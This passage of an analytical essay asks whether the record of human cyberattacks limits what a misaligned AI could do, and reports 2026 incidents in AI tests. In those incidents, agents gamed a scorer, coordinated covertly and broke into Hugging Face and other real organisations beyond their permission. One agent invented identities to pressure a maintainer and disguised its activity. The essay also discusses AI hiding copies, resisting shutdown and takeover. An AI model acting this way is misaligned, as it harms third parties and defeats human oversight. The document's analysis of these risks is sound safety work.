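The causes given for Microsoft and the FAA come from their own accounts, discussed below. The Workday entry comes from Hindustan Times' *Behind the week of US tech outages*, and the explanations for JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA come from WSOC-TV's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026). Workday, which runs personnel systems for about 11,500 organisations, had to block its customers while it checked its data. Its recovery site was supposed to be separate from the live system, but the test made the two interfere with each other.

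Microsoft's failure was the largest. Exame's *Por que o Outlook caiu?* (2026) reproduces an account by Charles Lamanna, a senior Microsoft executive. Microsoft had two independent gateways, deliberately made different, which are sets of servers that pass users' connections on to services such as email. In July it installed a change on one gateway that could make the servers freeze under heavy load. The change went out in stages over several weeks, and nobody noticed a problem for more than three months. Microsoft had tested mainly on older machines with fewer processor cores, where the defect was less severe.

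About fifteen hours before the failure, the Teams chat service switched automatically to the gateway that also handled email. Nearly 14% of that gateway's capacity was out of service, which Lamanna blamed on an unrelated fault and Microsoft (2026) later attributed to planned maintenance. Then North American traffic reached its daily peak. As servers froze, the system sent their users to the remaining servers, which also froze. Barriers meant to contain the problem within one group of servers did not work. At the worst point, more than 80% of the servers in North America had stopped responding, according to the final report as described in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage*.

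This kind of collapse can be sudden. Suppose 100 servers share 70 units of work, and a server freezes once its share goes above 0.95. If 14 servers are down for maintenance and Teams adds 11 units, the other 86 carry 0.942 each and keep working. When one more server fails, the remaining 85 carry 0.953 each, which is above the limit, and every later failure increases the load on the rest. Moving work to other servers normally protects the system, but here it spreads the failure to all of them.

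Service was down or badly impaired for 23 hours and 50 minutes. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that the outage affected hundreds of British hospitals, surgeries and community health services, where staff cancelled some operations and went back to paper records. It also reports problems in Singapore's courts and for Japanese government employees, and cites an Anderson Economic Group estimate of $7 billion in losses. If that estimate is roughly right, one supplier's mistake cost more than two-thirds as much as NotPetya, though quick estimates of this kind deserve little trust.

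Repair was slow partly because servers froze again as soon as they came back, overloaded by users waiting to connect. Engineers could not just undo the latest change, because the faulty one was months old. According to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), they had to take each server out of service, restart it, install the fix, restart it again and put it back. But the mail was waiting in queues, and Microsoft found no business messages permanently lost. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) reports that the company now plans smaller failure zones and stronger partitions within the gateway.

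The FAA stopped all departures nationwide from about 3:30 p.m. until 8:15 p.m. on 13 November. *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (Halldale, 2026) says that about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds had disrupted radar and radio at 17 of the agency's 22 main control centres. The excess traffic came from one site in Texas and another in Arkansas, where a contractor had been installing a new router. The network stabilised once the contractor cut off both sites.

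Some radar and radio channels kept working, and all of the roughly 3,500 aircraft in the air landed safely. Airlines and other operators cancelled about 12,500 flights that day, though not all because of the stoppage. Redundancy kept people safe but did not keep the service running. A system that can stop safely gives engineers time to repair it, which in this case took less than five hours.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that these outages were separate failures linked to maintenance and technical changes, and that no state or coordinated group had attacked, according to ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026). He also linked the NSA's outage to patches that followed the PHP alert. Vasant Dhar, a professor at New York University, told ABC that nobody had yet fully explained the outages. His criticism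 fits JPMorgan Chase, whose "software bug" explanation is vague. Microsoft and the FAA gave much more detail, and their accounts make sense without an attacker. An attack that breached an unclassified CIA system became public in the same period, but no one has linked it to the outages.

It is also unclear whether the week was part of a trend. TechRadar's *Plan for more disruption, not less* (2026) cites the researcher Rohit Krishnan's finding that it was probably the worst run of technology outages since August 2013. *The whole internet screams at once* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the head of research at Downdetector, a site that collects users' reports of outages, called the cluster partly coincidence and said outages were trending downward. Both findings can be true, since one very bad week can occur while outages are becoming less common overall.

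After its outage, Microsoft set a goal of getting urgent security fixes safely onto its systems worldwide within an hour. One earlier fix had taken five to six days, according to IBTimes UK. Faster delivery reduces the time attackers have to act, but also the time engineers have to notice a bad fix before it reaches every machine. CrowdStrike's update, for example, took down 8.5 million computers in 78 minutes.

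### What recovery depends on

All these recoveries depended on conditions that an attacker could try to remove.

The attack has to end. NotPetya ran once, and a faulty update does not adapt to the people repairing it. If an attacker keeps returning, speed of repair matters much more. Suppose a system takes *R* days to repair and then works for *A* days on average before the attacker breaks it again. The share of time it works is

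*A* ÷ (*A* + *R*)

If repairs take 10 days and the attacker needs 90 days to get back in, the system works 90% of the time. If the attacker needs only two days, it works 17% of the time, and rebuilding achieves little until the defenders find and fix the weakness that let the attacker in. Kyivstar and Ukrtelecom recovered although Russia kept attacking Ukraine, which suggests that even a determined state needed much longer to repeat a successful attack than the companies needed to repair the damage.

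Recovery also requires clean backups. In a 2024 survey by the security company Sophos, 94% of organisations hit by ransomware said the criminals had tried to damage their backups, and more than half of those attempts succeeded. A disconnected backup is safe from this but may still contain the intruder's tools. The SolarWinds backdoor stayed secret for 262 days, so a backup of the affected software made during that time could have restored the backdoor too. A company that kept backups for only thirty days would have had no clean one.

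People repairing a failed system need to communicate with each other. Maersk's staff could use WhatsApp because NotPetya had not affected it. During Microsoft's outage, engineers exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 group chats on Teams, which was itself one of the affected services. An internal memo described the response as a "fog of war". Teams recovered early because it could move to the other gateway; otherwise the engineers would have needed another way to work together. Power and telephone networks can also depend on each other. Grid operators need to talk to power stations to restart a dead grid, but mobile phone masts usually have batteries for only a few hours.

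Defenders also need tools they can trust. In 2026, attackers tampered with the update servers of AOMEI, which makes backup software that people use to recover from attacks. An even harder case involves the *compiler*, the program that turns the code people write into code a computer can run. In 1984, Ken Thompson, who helped create the Unix operating system, showed how a tampered compiler could add a backdoor to other programs and to every new version of itself, even when the code that people inspect is clean. Such an attack is difficult, but defenders who suspected one would need older or independently built tools before they could safely rebuild anything.

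Recovery is also easier when somebody unaffected can help. On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal, where some 60 million people live, lost almost all their electricity in a blackout that investigators did not attribute to an attack. Operators restarted the grid partly with power from France and Morocco, and most customers had electricity again by the next morning. The equipment was intact, the neighbouring grids were working, and nobody was trying to stop the repairs. The recovery is encouraging evidence about very large failures, but much weaker evidence about a blackout in which attackers have destroyed transformers, which can take more than two years to replace.

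Some of these conditions are easier to remove than others. An attacker can spoil one company's backups, but it is much harder to spoil those of thousands of organisations that back up their data in different ways, some offline or on paper. Nobody has yet removed several of the conditions in many countries at once.

### Harm that nobody can undo

A company with a backup can restore a stolen file within minutes, but the thief still has the information. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people, including 5.6 million sets of fingerprints, which the victims could not change as they could a password. Backups gave no protection because the government had never lost its own copies. Stolen military plans and the names of secret agents can cause harm years later, though even very damaging leaks do not by themselves stop hospitals or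 power stations from working.

Deaths are the clearest irreversible harm. In June 2024 criminals attacked Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals, and one of the hospital trusts later confirmed that a long wait for a test result had contributed to a patient's death. Researchers at the University of Minnesota estimated in 2023 that ransomware attacks on American hospitals had killed between 42 and 67 patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, from 2016 to 2021. They compared death rates among patients already in hospital when an attack began with the rates at other times and at other hospitals. The estimate is uncertain because the attacks were few, and it leaves out younger patients and anyone ambulances had to take elsewhere.

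The number of deaths depends heavily on how long repairs take. Hospitals can work from paper for a few days, and most have generators, but dialysis patients usually need treatment about three times a week. After Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico in September 2017, engineers took eleven months to restore electricity to nearly everyone. Researchers commissioned by the island's government estimated that all the storm's effects together had caused 2,975 more deaths than normal by the following February.

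## Would a misaligned AI share these limits?

The optimistic argument works only if the limits on human attackers would also hold for a misaligned AI. The reply to it has premises of its own:

1. Much of the restraint came from the attackers. They were few and expensive, they wanted money or worked for a government, they feared punishment, and they depended on the society they attacked.
2. A capable misaligned AI could be numerous, fast and patient, and it need not care about money or prison.
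3. Target-side limits might not be enough on their own, because recovery assumes that the attack ends and that people control the repairs.
4. Therefore past attacks by people are weak evidence about such an AI.

This argument removes one reason for confidence that a catastrophe will be avoided, but someone who accepts it could still be optimistic for other reasons.

### Who was looking for the flaws

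In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explained why the kind of attacker matters. He imagines a program that accepts about 10²⁴⁰⁰ different inputs, of which 10¹⁰⁰ make it misbehave. A random input then has a one in 10²³⁰⁰ chance of doing so, and a billion random inputs a second would not cause a failure before the end of the universe. Someone who understands the program may still find a bad input by searching for one. For Yudkowsky, the danger comes from the search, whether or not the searcher is hostile.

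This supports the first premise, because people find the flaws they have a reason to look for. Thieves looked for flaws that would get them money, and spies looked for flaws that would get them secrets. Some military hackers have surely looked for ways to disable a country's essential services, but they were preparing for a war that has not happened. The record therefore shows little about what a determined search for the most damaging flaws would find.

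Companies' tolerance of fraud depends on similar assumptions. A former fraud-prevention consultant, commenting on Yudkowsky's sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, described how badly even famous companies can handle fraud, but doubted that this was a mistake. Fraud costs such a company a small part of its budget each year, and only losses a hundred times as large would ruin it. The commenter was arguing against security experts, whose warnings, if correct, implied that the world's financial system could collapse any day. But the commenter also asked whether fraudsters were about to become much more numerous and powerful, and the companies' tolerance is reasonable only if they are not.

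The best objection to the first premise is that the targets also limited the damage. Sandworm wanted to black out parts of Ukraine, and engineers restored power within hours. Nobody has measured how much each side contributed. If the attackers' own limits reduced NotPetya's damage tenfold, an attacker without those limits would have caused $100 billion of damage, or $1 trillion if the reduction was a hundredfold.

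### Three hundred million copies

The second premise comes mainly from Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), he asks whether AI systems could win if they attacked people, leaving aside whether they would want to. He assumes AI that can do whatever a person working remotely at a computer can do, without requiring superhuman intelligence. He argues that the danger comes from how many copies there could be.

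Karnofsky supposes that training the AI takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ a second. The computing power that trained it could then run copies for a total of

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

That is about 300 million years of work, or 300 million copies working for a year. They would outnumber the American armed forces by more than a hundred to one and equal about 6% of the world's working-age population. They could also earn money to rent more computers and run more copies.

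Both inputs are rough guesses, and a tenfold error in either would change the number of copies tenfold. Still, Herley assumed one criminal for every thousand internet users, whereas 300 million copies and about six billion users would mean one copy for every twenty users. The copies would then have time to attack the people whom human attackers ignored.

A misaligned AI would still have reason to care about money. Karnofsky expects one to make money, since it would have to pay for servers. Unlike a gang, though, it would not need to profit from each attack, and it could spend what it earned in one place on damage in another. It could not be imprisoned, but its operators could shut it down or retrain it, and an AI with its own aims might try hard to avoid that. The expected cost of punishment, *a* × *P* in the earlier inequality, would therefore not be zero, but it would be smaller for an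 AI with copies elsewhere, because losing one copy would do it little harm.

### What an AI would depend on

An AI needs chips, electricity and working networks. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs at most about 10¹⁵ calculations a second and draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its cooling and supporting equipment. Running Karnofsky's population of 300 million copies at once would take about 30 million of these chips and 42 gigawatts, more than Britain's average electricity consumption. Newer chips need less power for the same work, but nobody could hide a population of that size.

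At the same rates, ten thousand copies need about a thousand chips and 1.4 megawatts, which an ordinary business customer could rent. That is a small number of copies compared with 300 million, but a very large hacking team. Their first difficulty would be getting out of the developer's computers. The *weights* of a leading model, the numbers produced by training that make up the model, can fill hundreds of gigabytes or more, so a developer that watches its outgoing traffic has a fair chance of noticing the theft.

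Dependence on society would also restrain an AI trying to keep running. A data centre's backup generators typically have fuel for a day or two, so an AI that caused a lasting blackout would soon shut itself down unless it had secured its own power supply. Chip failures would threaten it more slowly. If 5% of chips failed each year and nobody made new ones, half would still work after thirteen years. But replacing them would require chip factories, which take years to build and depend on specialised suppliers in many countries. This physical work stays slow even if the planning becomes very fast.

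A misaligned AI's dependence on infrastructure is probably the best reason to doubt that it would soon cause a collapse, but this dependence protects people less well than it seems to. An AI that needs power stations has a reason to keep them running, but it may also have a reason to control them. The loss of government across many countries counts as a civilizational catastrophe even if the electricity supply keeps working. Karnofsky imagines AI systems that mostly behave well while companies put them in charge of more machinery, then turn on people only when they can win. Dependence would delay such an attack without removing the reason for it.

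Karnofsky gives a similar answer to the objection that AI has no body. An AI could pay, deceive or threaten people into doing physical work for it, or operate robots remotely. But in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Even if they are right, an AI may not need to persuade people to do that, since someone who installs servers for a front company is doing an ordinary job at ordinary pay. Human helpers can still make mistakes or go to the police, so an AI that relies on them shares one of the human attacker's weaknesses.

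### Tracing and shutting down the copies

Cloud companies have customer records and can switch off a server in seconds, which gives defenders a power over AI that they never had over hackers in Moscow or Pyongyang. But if an AI had copies in 100 places and investigators had an independent 95% chance of finding each one, they would find all 100 only 0.6% of the time. To have an even chance of finding them all, they would need a 99.3% chance of finding each. Finding one copy might lead investigators to the others, though, if the copies communicate or share a bank account.

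A misaligned AI would also have difficulty hiding. According to Futurism, researchers at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, did not think in 2026 that any model they had studied could go rogue on a large scale and conceal the evidence. Karnofsky argues, however, that more capable systems might hide by renting servers through human allies or faking normal work on a company's own machines.

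The *Infinite Potential* exercises, run by the research organisation RAND, illustrate how an AI attack could confuse a government. Participants played the senior security advisers of an American president during a global cyberattack. About a week into the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading through digital infrastructure "without known motives", as RAND put it. Participants needed to know who was responsible before they could shape an international response, and they could not have deterred an attacker without knowing what it wanted to keep. The game's designers chose when to reveal the culprit, so the exercise does not show how long it would really take to identify one.

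If copies of a rogue AI had spread worldwide, the remaining options would be drastic. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three: disabling electronics with a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, shutting down the global internet, and releasing specialised AI to fight the rogue one. According to an article in Vox, an AI that had copied itself would be so hard to switch off that stopping it might mean shutting down large parts of the internet. The pulse and the shutdown would also disrupt hospitals, payments and power companies, so a government that used either might cause much of the catastrophe it wanted to prevent.

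Yudkowsky advises against relying on anybody's speed. A developer could build an AI that stops and waits for approval whenever it improves by more than a set amount or discovers a new ability. If the operator is asleep, the result is then a delay instead of a disaster. This is sensible, but it works only on copies the developer still controls, and only if the waiting rule works. MIRI's dialogue goes further, saying that if an AI would hurt people as soon as it became able to, its developers should not be running it at all.

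### Defences at the target

Narayanan and Kapoor make the main case that target-side limits could be enough. They want society to invest in resilience, in which they include preventing harm as well as recovering from it. They argue that the primary defences must lie "downstream" of the AI model, in whatever an attack has to get past. A model cannot distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a fraudster's, so email filters and secure browsers have to stop the fraud. They would do the same if a misaligned AI sent the email. Defenders can also use AI to find the flaws in their own systems before attackers do.

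*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), by the same authors, is less confident. It expects schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk, and does not expect the transition to be smooth by default. It recommends public investment in these organisations' defences, and argues that restricting AI models could gain only a few months because freely downloadable models follow closely behind the best ones. Public investment may be the right remedy, but the need for it means that the target-side limits the optimist counts on are not yet fully in place.

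The third premise raises two further problems. An AI with thousands of copies could look for a new way in while people were still closing the old one. People also increasingly use AI to repair systems, and if that AI were a copy of the misaligned model, it might leave a backdoor in the systems it helped rebuild.

Adding more AI monitors built on one model cannot reduce the risk below the chance that the model is misaligned. This is another common-mode failure, in which one flaw defeats several defences at once. Yudkowsky makes a related point by imagining a lock with seven keys hidden in seven places. An intruder who has found the first two has probably discovered a way around the whole arrangement, so the other five add little protection.

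Defenders can avoid part of this by using models from different developers, or by having a simpler, more reliable system check a more capable one, a method Narayanan and Kapoor describe. A disconnected backup works regardless of an AI's goals. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that relying on a few models would create a monoculture like that of Windows.

But they admit that some of the policies they favour, such as releasing models openly to encourage competition, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Society may therefore have to choose which kind of attacker to prepare for. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* discusses the more ambitious hope that safeguards could protect American infrastructure even from an artificial superintelligence. Safeguards that could do this would also stop a rogue state or a company that tried to seize power with an obedient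 AI. Nobody has been able to test such safeguards against a superintelligence.

### Odd aims and harmful ones

A misaligned AI might not have dangerous goals. An AI that had learned to seek praise instead of giving accurate answers would be misaligned, but it would have no obvious reason to attack a power grid.

The usual answer is that many harmless-sounding aims give an AI a reason to take control. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* illustrates this with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that maximises its reward. Its inventor, Marcus Hutter, imagined that people would control the reward and use it to train the agent. His student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI would get more reward by seizing the reward signal and making sure nobody could take it back. AIXI would be working as designed if it did this, because it pursues only reward.

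Real AI systems may be quite unlike AIXI. The AI researcher Quintin Pope, in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), argues that training a system to do something rarely makes that thing its goal. Water flows downhill without digging out lake beds so that it can flow further, and language models predict text without trying to make the world's text easier to predict. This is a good argument against assuming that every AI will pursue its training objective without limit. It applies less well to systems that developers deliberately train to achieve goals over long periods, because such systems may learn that access and resources help with nearly any goal.

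Narayanan and Kapoor add that companies test AI before they trust it. If a robot stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly, people would stop using it long before anyone let it run a factory. Testing should therefore catch obvious misalignment, but not an AI that understood the tests and behaved well until it had more power. They treat that possibility as an engineering problem, though an important one. They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle whether it is.

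Pope also rejects the comparison between AI alignment and computer security. A defence that blocks 99% of new attacks soon blocks almost none, because attackers adapt to it. Nobody is plotting against a training method during training, so one that gives an AI good values 99% of the time stays that good, and he thinks it would be very close to a full solution.

Pope is right that training need not involve an opponent. But a method that works 99% of the time may not be enough if many developers use it. If they trained 100 capable systems and the failures were independent, there would be a 63% chance that at least one was misaligned. Pope also accepts that a sufficiently bad failure would itself create an adversary, so his argument is about how to avoid making a hostile AI. The record of cyberattacks is evidence about what happens after somebody has made one, and the comparison with security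 still applies at that stage.

### NotPetya with four attackers

The table shows which limits would hold for four hypothetical attackers with different aims but the same abilities. Each has exactly what Sandworm had in June 2017: the tampered accounting program, the stolen American exploits and the tool for collecting passwords.

| Attacker | Nothing to gain from erasing data | Fear of punishment | Dependence on society | The attack ends | People control the repairs |
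|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal gang | Holds | Partly holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| State | Fails | Partly holds | Holds for most states | Usually holds | Holds |
| AI that wants to keep running | Mostly holds | Partly holds, as fear of shutdown | Holds until it has its own power and chips | Uncertain | Holds unless repairers rely on a copy of it |
| AI that wants people disempowered | Fails | Partly holds, as fear of shutdown | Only delays an attack | Fails | Holds unless repairers rely on a copy of it |

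The actual attacker was a state. A criminal gang would have made the decryption keys work to get paid. Many companies would still have lost weeks of business, but fewer would have lost their data for good.

An AI whose goal was to keep running would gain little from an attack like NotPetya. Erasing half a million computers would destroy machines it could have used and start a worldwide hunt for the attacker. It would more likely stay hidden, as the SolarWinds spies did, while it collected passwords and computing power. Most of the time it would be less destructive than Sandworm, the group behind NotPetya, but it would be much harder to get rid of. Its victims might lose very little until they tried to remove it, and then it could have a reason to threaten them or erase their systems.

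An AI that wants people disempowered would have no reason to spare anyone outside Ukraine or to stop after one attack. Yet with the means used in NotPetya, it could not do much more damage than Sandworm did. Once companies had patched their computers and changed their passwords, a second attack by the same route would have achieved far less. Even Halstead and Righetti's worst case for a modified NotPetya fell far short of a collapse. A clever AI would therefore wait instead of launching such an attack.

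The reply to the optimist therefore depends on the second premise, that an AI would have far greater means, as well as on motive. Suppose that 50 people took six months to prepare NotPetya, and that ten thousand copies of an AI worked as fast as those people. The copies could prepare 200 such attacks in the same time and launch them all on one day. There would not be enough consultants to give every victim the help that Maersk had.

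The copies would have to stay hidden inside 200 suppliers while they prepared. If each supplier had a 1% chance a month of discovering them, the chance of all the copies staying hidden for six months would be about one in 170,000. At the rate estimated for SolarWinds, about 0.17% a month, that chance would be 13%. The danger therefore depends heavily on how good AI becomes at hiding.

The fourth premise holds for only part of the record. Decades of restraint by thieves and governments are very weak evidence about how an AI with other aims would behave. But Ukraine's quick repairs under repeated attack are evidence about any attacker that leaves the equipment intact.

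Critics say the pessimists have no better evidence. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* relies on vague theory, parables and analogies. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate jobs, so they have an interest in the answer, but their criticism has some force. Optimists who cite cybersecurity are also arguing by analogy. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are optimists, write that AI risk has no useful reference class, meaning no set of similar past events from which to calculate a probability. If they are right, neither side can use the history of hacking to reliably estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe.

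### Learning from failures that people survive

Defenders became better at security by suffering many attacks. In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan recall a time when fifteen-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites and search engines. Companies responded by paying outsiders to report flaws, patching faster and building safer browsers. Researchers also developed *fuzzers*, programs that feed software huge numbers of strange inputs to find what breaks it. Fuzzers have long found flaws at a scale no person could match, and anyone can download one. Defenders made them a standard tool, and Kapoor and Narayanan take this as a sign that society can also absorb AI that finds flaws.

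Learning of this kind can be slow. *Security Mindset*, by someone who has tested companies' defences since 2000, describes reporting the same flaw to one client year after year. The flaw let an attacker plant code on a web page that would run in other visitors' browsers. Each year the client blocked the particular attack from the last report, and a slightly different one worked. The whole industry needed many examples before it understood that the lasting fix is to convert any text a visitor submits into a form that browsers display but never run.

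Computer security could learn from many real failures because a breach seldom destroys a company. The retailer TJX suffered one of the largest data thefts in history and paid millions of dollars in fines, but its share price soon recovered. The same author doubts that AI researchers will have many real failures to study, because the first serious one could kill everybody.

A small calculation shows how much this matters. If people need 20 examples to learn how to prevent some kind of failure, and each has a probability *r* of doing damage that nobody can undo, the chance of getting through all 20 is

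(1 − *r*)²⁰

The chance is 82% if *r* is 1%, and about 1% if *r* is 20%. Trial and error works very well for website flaws, where *r* is practically zero, but it would be a terrible way to learn about failures that are often final.

Optimists can answer that small failures will come first. Today's AI systems misbehave often and visibly, including in the break-ins of 2026, and developers can study each case while the damage is still limited. Karnofsky also expects warning signs but doubts they would be enough. He compares the situation to a revolution, in which people who have avoided hopeless fights quickly start fighting once they see a chance to win.

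They disagree about whether weak systems fail in the same way as strong ones. If weak systems do, every small accident is useful practice. But an AI that hid its aims until it could succeed would cause none of the small accidents that matter most, and fixing the faults behind other systems' accidents might only improve behaviour under observation. Yudkowsky's sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, adds that the builders of a very new kind of system have to invent their own good practices because there are none to look up.

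Researchers can produce some of the missing examples by training a small model to conceal a goal, then checking whether colleagues who do not know the goal can find it. Developers can also give each new system very little access at first, so that people can undo its early mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to do this anyway, because badly controlled AI is bad for business. Limiting access at first protects people only if the system behaves as well with a lot of access as it did with a little.

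## What AI agents did to real systems in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that AI agents under test had attacked real organisations that nobody had told them to attack. In September Australia's prime minister announced that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website. None of these agents could profit from an attack or be imprisoned for it, so the cases are the first real evidence about attackers without human motives.

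Much of this evidence comes from the agents' *chain of thought*, the working notes that a model writes before it acts. These notes may be incomplete or wrong about why a model acted, but investigators rarely have such detailed notes from a human hacker.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. To pass a task, an agent has to exploit a specific vulnerability and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. An unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, was responsible for most of the activity, and some agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards its public models have so that it could measure the agents' full ability. It had also tried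 to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another.

The trouble began with tasks that the agents could not do but rarely gave up on. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of these may have had no solution. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

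The agents discovered that an internal service that supplied their software packages also let them leave messages for one another and reach the internet. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two of its researchers and one from Redwood Research counted roughly 1,200 agents on this message board between 8 and 13 July. The agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They divided the work, though not always well, and some complained that others were getting in their way.

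The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct flags, but they had concluded from a paper about the test that the automatic scorer would also check how they got them. METR's investigators think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make this check, so the agents could have submitted their flags on the first day without the attack.

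On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed on the internet. Over the next three days agents ran commands on 41 of the company's servers, obtained credentials for several of its other systems, and downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Hugging Face closed the holes, rebuilt the affected machines and changed its credentials. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the company found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets. The article also reports that AI companies' safeguards could not distinguish Hugging Face's investigators from attackers, so Hugging Face had to use a downloadable Chinese model to reconstruct what had happened.

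Many agents wrote in their notes that they had no permission to do this. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO", which it took for authorisation. A few left the message board on ethical grounds, and some took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in, some perhaps only briefly. Refusal by individual agents gives little protection when there are so many of them, since even if 99% of 1,200 agents had refused, twelve would still have attacked.

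### Who noticed, and what ended it

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, cut off the agents' access on 13 July and reported the attack to law enforcement. It did not know who was responsible when it went public on 16 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI noticed unusual activity only on 19 July, by which time agents had gained control of part of its own research network. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion, which suggested that the two companies were investigating the same attack. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* gives a similar account of OpenAI's delay, citing people familiar with the investigation.

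OpenAI had missed earlier chances. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym agents, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken over the package service. They blocked the known routes, and testing resumed two days later. The leaders of that response did not recognise the significance of the message board.

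Hugging Face's defenders were only partly responsible for ending the attack. A large share of the agents' runs, including those of all the main coordinators that METR identified, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. METR's investigators do not know why. The remaining agents had also found little about the scorer and were already focusing less on Hugging Face when the company shut them out.

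Herley's condition that an attack's gain must exceed its cost would not have predicted this attack, because the agents gained nothing and OpenAI paid for the computing. (The human hacker behind the South Korean thefts, by contrast, reportedly used an AI tool to look for buyers.) Some agents also volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks, because the results might help the others, so a threat to end one agent's run would presumably have done little to deter them.

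One limit on human attackers still held for the agents, which was that they had no use for damage. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face came through fairly well partly because damaging its systems would not have helped the agents pass a test. The SolarWinds spies left their victims' data intact for a similar reason.

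### Anthropic's three break-ins

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, in six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed, a Claude model broke into real systems, which belonged to three organisations. In each of the six runs, the model had to find a flag on a fictional target's network, and its instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access. The models did have internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which ran the test environment.

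The three models involved each behaved differently once there were signs that their targets were real. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that happened to share its name with the fictional target. Each time, it eventually recognised that the company's systems were real but carried on. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data.

Mythos 5 published a malicious program in a public library of Python software. It was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one belonging to a security company. Early on, the model had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then reasoned that it must still be in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year as 2026. The third model, a newer one that Anthropic used only for research, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one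 company's application. It then concluded that the company was real and stopped.

Lack of money delayed Mythos 5 only briefly. It needed a phone number to open an email account, tried several ways to get money for one and failed, then found a free email provider that would accept it. The earliest break-in dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July had not noticed anything. The software library's security system, however, removed the malicious program automatically.

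Anthropic considers these cases closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models were pursuing their assigned aim and were wrong about where they were. The company has an interest in that interpretation, but it is convincing for the early part of each run. It does not excuse Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising its mistake. Anthropic also noted that only its newest model stopped on its own, and warned against drawing a firm conclusion from three uncontrolled cases.

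### AISI's 122 runs

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran seven models 122 times on simulated networks in July. To see what a capable attacker could do, it deliberately left the internet open and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, so the agents did not have to escape to reach real systems. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

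AISI counted break-ins or attempted break-ins in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or 21%. Anthropic counted only successful break-ins and found them in about one in 23,500 of the runs it reviewed, so the two rates are not really comparable. Open internet access probably also explains much of the gap. Faulty instructions may have added to it, because in some runs they made the task appear impossible within the rules. But agents also went outside the task in runs where they had everything they needed.

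In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused the code. AISI's agents made this attempt within about three days, while whoever put the backdoor in XZ Utils spent more than two years using similar pressure.

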